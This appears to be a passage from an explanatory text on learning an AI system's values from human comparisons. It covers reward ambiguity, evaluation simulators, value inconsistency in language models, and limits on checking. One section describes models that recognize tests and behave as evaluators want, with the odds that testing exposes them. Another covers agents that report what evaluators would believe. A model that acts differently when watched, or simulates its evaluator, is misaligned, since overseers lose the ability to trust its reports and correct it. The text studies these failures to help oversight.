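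Unreliable answers make checking take even longer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The same result would be expected if each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong. At that error rate, a majority of five answers is right about 94% of the time, but collecting five answers makes each contrast take five times as long. Clear preferences were more consistent than slight ones, so designers could save time by repeating only the close calls.

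### A rule that no hypothesis mentions

More samples can't reveal a value that is missing from every candidate. Suppose the parcel robot starts work in a hospital. People want it to stay away from the wards at night because it wakes patients, but H1, H2 and H3 cover only time, private rooms and collisions. Route P takes 6 minutes and passes a ward, while route Q takes 9 minutes along a service corridor. Neither crosses a private room or risks a collision.

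All three hypotheses favor P, and so does every variation on them, whatever penalties it assigns to rooms and collisions. The information gain from asking about this trip is therefore zero, and a program that ranks situations by disagreement will put it last.

An overseer might notice the problem before the robot starts work if a contrast about something else happened to be set in a hospital at night and the display marked the wards and showed the time of day. If the display listed only minutes, rooms and collisions, the overseer would have no reason to object. If nobody notices the problem beforehand, a nurse will probably be the first to notice it once the robot is working.

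The designers could also have the overseer review random trips, including those on which the candidates agree. If one trip in 500 passes a ward at night, reviewing 60 trips gives an 11% chance of seeing one. To raise the chance to 95%, the overseer would have to review about 1,500 trips, which takes 25 hours at one trip a minute.

Once somebody notices the omission, the designer can add wards to the list of features. He and Dragan describe how their program would then repeat its inference with the longer list, using all the reward functions the designer has written so far. If the designer wrote those for buildings without wards, they provide no evidence about the new penalty, so the designer also has to write one for a hospital.

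The contrast is just as uninformative when all the candidates include wards but are wrong about them in the same way, as the members of an ensemble may be.

### Hypotheses that no available test can separate

Two reward functions can also differ on paper but lead to the same behavior in every situation that the designers can test. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences each kind of evidence leaves open. Some of them are harmless. In *potential shaping*, for example, R(s, a, s′) becomes

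R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each situation an arbitrary number. When the program adds up the rewards along a trajectory, the extra terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting situation. All trajectories from the same start change by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the standard result that an expert's behavior can't settle this ambiguity, however rich the data are.

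If the robot stays in the environment where it learned, most kinds of evidence leave unresolved only those differences between value hypotheses that don't affect its best policy. If the environment changes, those differences can matter. Suppose the robot can go through a swing door, where it bumps into someone 10% of the time, or take a detour with a reward of −4.

| Reward function | Clear passage | Collision | Average for the door, 10% collisions | Average for the door, 50% collisions |
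|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | −1 | −11 | −2 | −6 |
| R₂ | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With 10% collisions, the robot uses the door under both functions. In a busier building with 50% collisions, it takes the detour under R₁ but still uses the door under R₂, which gives no weight to collisions.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward function and any two environments, there is a second reward function that leads to the same behavior in the first environment but in the second can give any average reward to every action whose effects have changed. Watching the robot's choices in the first environment can't rule this function out. The proof requires rewards that depend on the resulting situation s′, as the collision penalty does.

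The overseer can learn more by comparing outcomes. Someone who wants R₁ will prefer a clip of a clear passage to one of a collision, while the two clips score the same under R₂. Under the usual model of noisy choice, unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards for events that can't happen in the test environment. A contrast should therefore show both the plan and what happens when it goes wrong. Comparisons made in an office still provide no evidence about hospital wards.

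In practice, the model of human choice is also wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can realistically eliminate either this error or the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Learning the model of human choice along with the reward does not easily solve the problem. They cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if a learner infers both from the same data and prefers the simplest overall explanation, degenerate solutions are always possible.

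### Outcomes that people cannot judge

In the cases so far, the overseer could have given the right answer if the right situation had come up. Friedl and colleagues study questions about *latent* variables, which the people asking can't observe. They call an answer honest if it reports what the agent considers most likely. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would believe.

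As in the earlier example of code with subtle bugs, even perfectly accurate feedback may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is capable enough becomes an evaluation simulator.

For the result on accurate feedback, Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method doesn't favor one agent over another that is equally good, and that the feedback depends only on what the agent does. They also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. The result for predictable mistakes has further conditions, including that the agent's answer doesn't affect what it describes.

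Indifference is the assumption most open to dispute. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and a method might happen to favor honesty. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but suggest that future work could use feedback based on the agent's internal workings.

A contrast can avoid the problem when the program has information that the overseer would lack in real life. Suppose staff report only the collisions they see. A robot that minimizes collisions and one that minimizes reported collisions will look the same in the staff's reports, but a simulator can show both reported and unreported collisions. A simulator can't show an outcome that nobody knows how to model, such as how a chatbot's career advice will turn out in ten years. The overseer can then only judge which of two pieces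 of advice sounds better.

### Slow harms and short answers

Some harms build up over time. If the robot blocks a corridor for 30 seconds on each trip, every clip looks harmless, but 60 trips a day block it for half an hour. Plans as short as He and Dragan's would not show this. Longer simulations take more computing power and more of the overseer's time, and small errors in the simulator have longer to add up. A running total of the minutes blocked would make the harm obvious, but the designers would have to think of counting them.

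A language model may favor different values in long answers than in short ones. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of small open models. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. An algorithm designed to rank players of team games turned the choices into a score for each of 301 values. For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

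Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and training the models to follow human preferences improved the match only modestly. Scores also varied with the number of arguments. Scores from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched scores from 5. Part of the mismatch between short and long answers may come from the measurements, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. Larger models may also be more consistent, since these had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, an overseer who has approved a model's one-line choices has little reason to assume that its long reports will reflect the same priorities. If people will use the system for long reports, the contrasts should include them, even if each pair takes seven minutes.

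A small change to an option can also reverse a model's choice. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) prepared seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard for 41.3% of outcome-alternative pairs, or 58.6% when it reasoned before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

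The test is strict, because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. But it shows why a single contrast is weak evidence about a language model's values. If the model protects privacy when the stakes are moderate, the overseer can't assume it will also do so when they are higher. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because testing one model on all 100 outcomes requires about 420,000 calls to the model.

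### Systems that behave differently when tested

All these methods assume that a system's behavior in a test is a fair sample of its behavior in use. This assumption can fail whenever something in the input distinguishes the two. The cause may be innocent, such as a camera image that is cleaner in simulation than in a real corridor. A capable language model might also recognize an artificial scenario and respond as its evaluators seem to want.

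The policy is π(a | s, t), where t is 1 in a test and 0 in ordinary use. The overseer sees only behavior with t = 1. Two systems that match in every test can differ completely when t = 0. Because the test results are equally likely under either system, a Bayesian update on them leaves the odds between the two unchanged.

An overseer may still find a fault if the system sometimes fails to recognize a test. Suppose the fault shows up in every test the system fails to recognize and in no others. If the system recognizes each test independently with probability 0.9, ten tests have a 65% chance of exposing the fault. At 0.99, the chance is less than 10%, and if recognition is perfect, no number of tests will expose it.

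Contrasts may be especially easy to recognize as tests, because a request that forces a choice between two values often looks contrived. The danger that a system will act differently when tested is greatest for trained and steered language models. It is smaller for a planner that computes behavior from an explicit reward function, since the planner has no separate way of acting in tests. Designers can reduce the risk by building tests from real requests and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. A difference between the two is a warning even before anyone knows which values are involved.

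### Making limited checking go further

Designers can have the program sample a hypothesis more often when mistakes would do more harm if it were true. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 2%, and the current robot's regret would be 500 if it were true, compared with an average of 5 under the other hypotheses. If the program samples in proportion to probability times regret, it draws the rare hypothesis 10/(10 + 4.9) ≈ 67% of the time, so ten samples will almost certainly include it. The program then has to correct for this weighting when it estimates probabilities.

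Calculating regret for every sample would require the planning that this is meant to avoid, but rewards like Brown and colleagues' allow a rough first pass. The program can run the current policy once, record its feature totals and multiply them by each of the 100,000 sampled weights. It then plans only for the samples where the policy scores badly. Some of these will be false alarms, because some reward functions may give every available behavior a low score.

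Careful selection beat random choice in most of the small simulated worlds described earlier, but it did not do so reliably for language models. Probability and regret are also both calculated from the candidates, so neither can be used to identify a hospital ward that no candidate includes.

AI models can also prepare or screen contrasts. In *PlaylistEval*, a model picked out the relevant moments from long videos, and the display underlined the differences between the two answers. In 93% of ratings, people chose the answer that the test's designers intended to win. This suggests people can judge long material from selected parts, although it doesn't show how much the selection helped.

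Ajayi and colleagues used AI to screen test items. People reviewed 146 sets of outcomes and found 35 that needed revision. An audit by GPT-5.5 then reduced the 146 sets to the 100 used in the experiment, removing any set that the AI judge ranked differently from the intended order. That rule makes sense when the right order is obvious, but for contrasts about values it could remove the cases on which people and the AI disagree. The overseer should look at a random sample of what the AI rejects. If 2% of the rejected contrasts matter, a random sample of 150 will include at least one that matters 95% of the time.

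Other kinds of evidence can fill some of the remaining gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, provided each resolves something the other doesn't. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so gathering evidence in several environments may help more than asking another kind of question in the same one. Complaints and incident reports are useful because they come from environments the designers never simulated. The proof assumes unlimited data and people who behave as the model predicts, and it doesn't estimate how many wrong values a real combination of contrasts, monitoring and complaints would catch.
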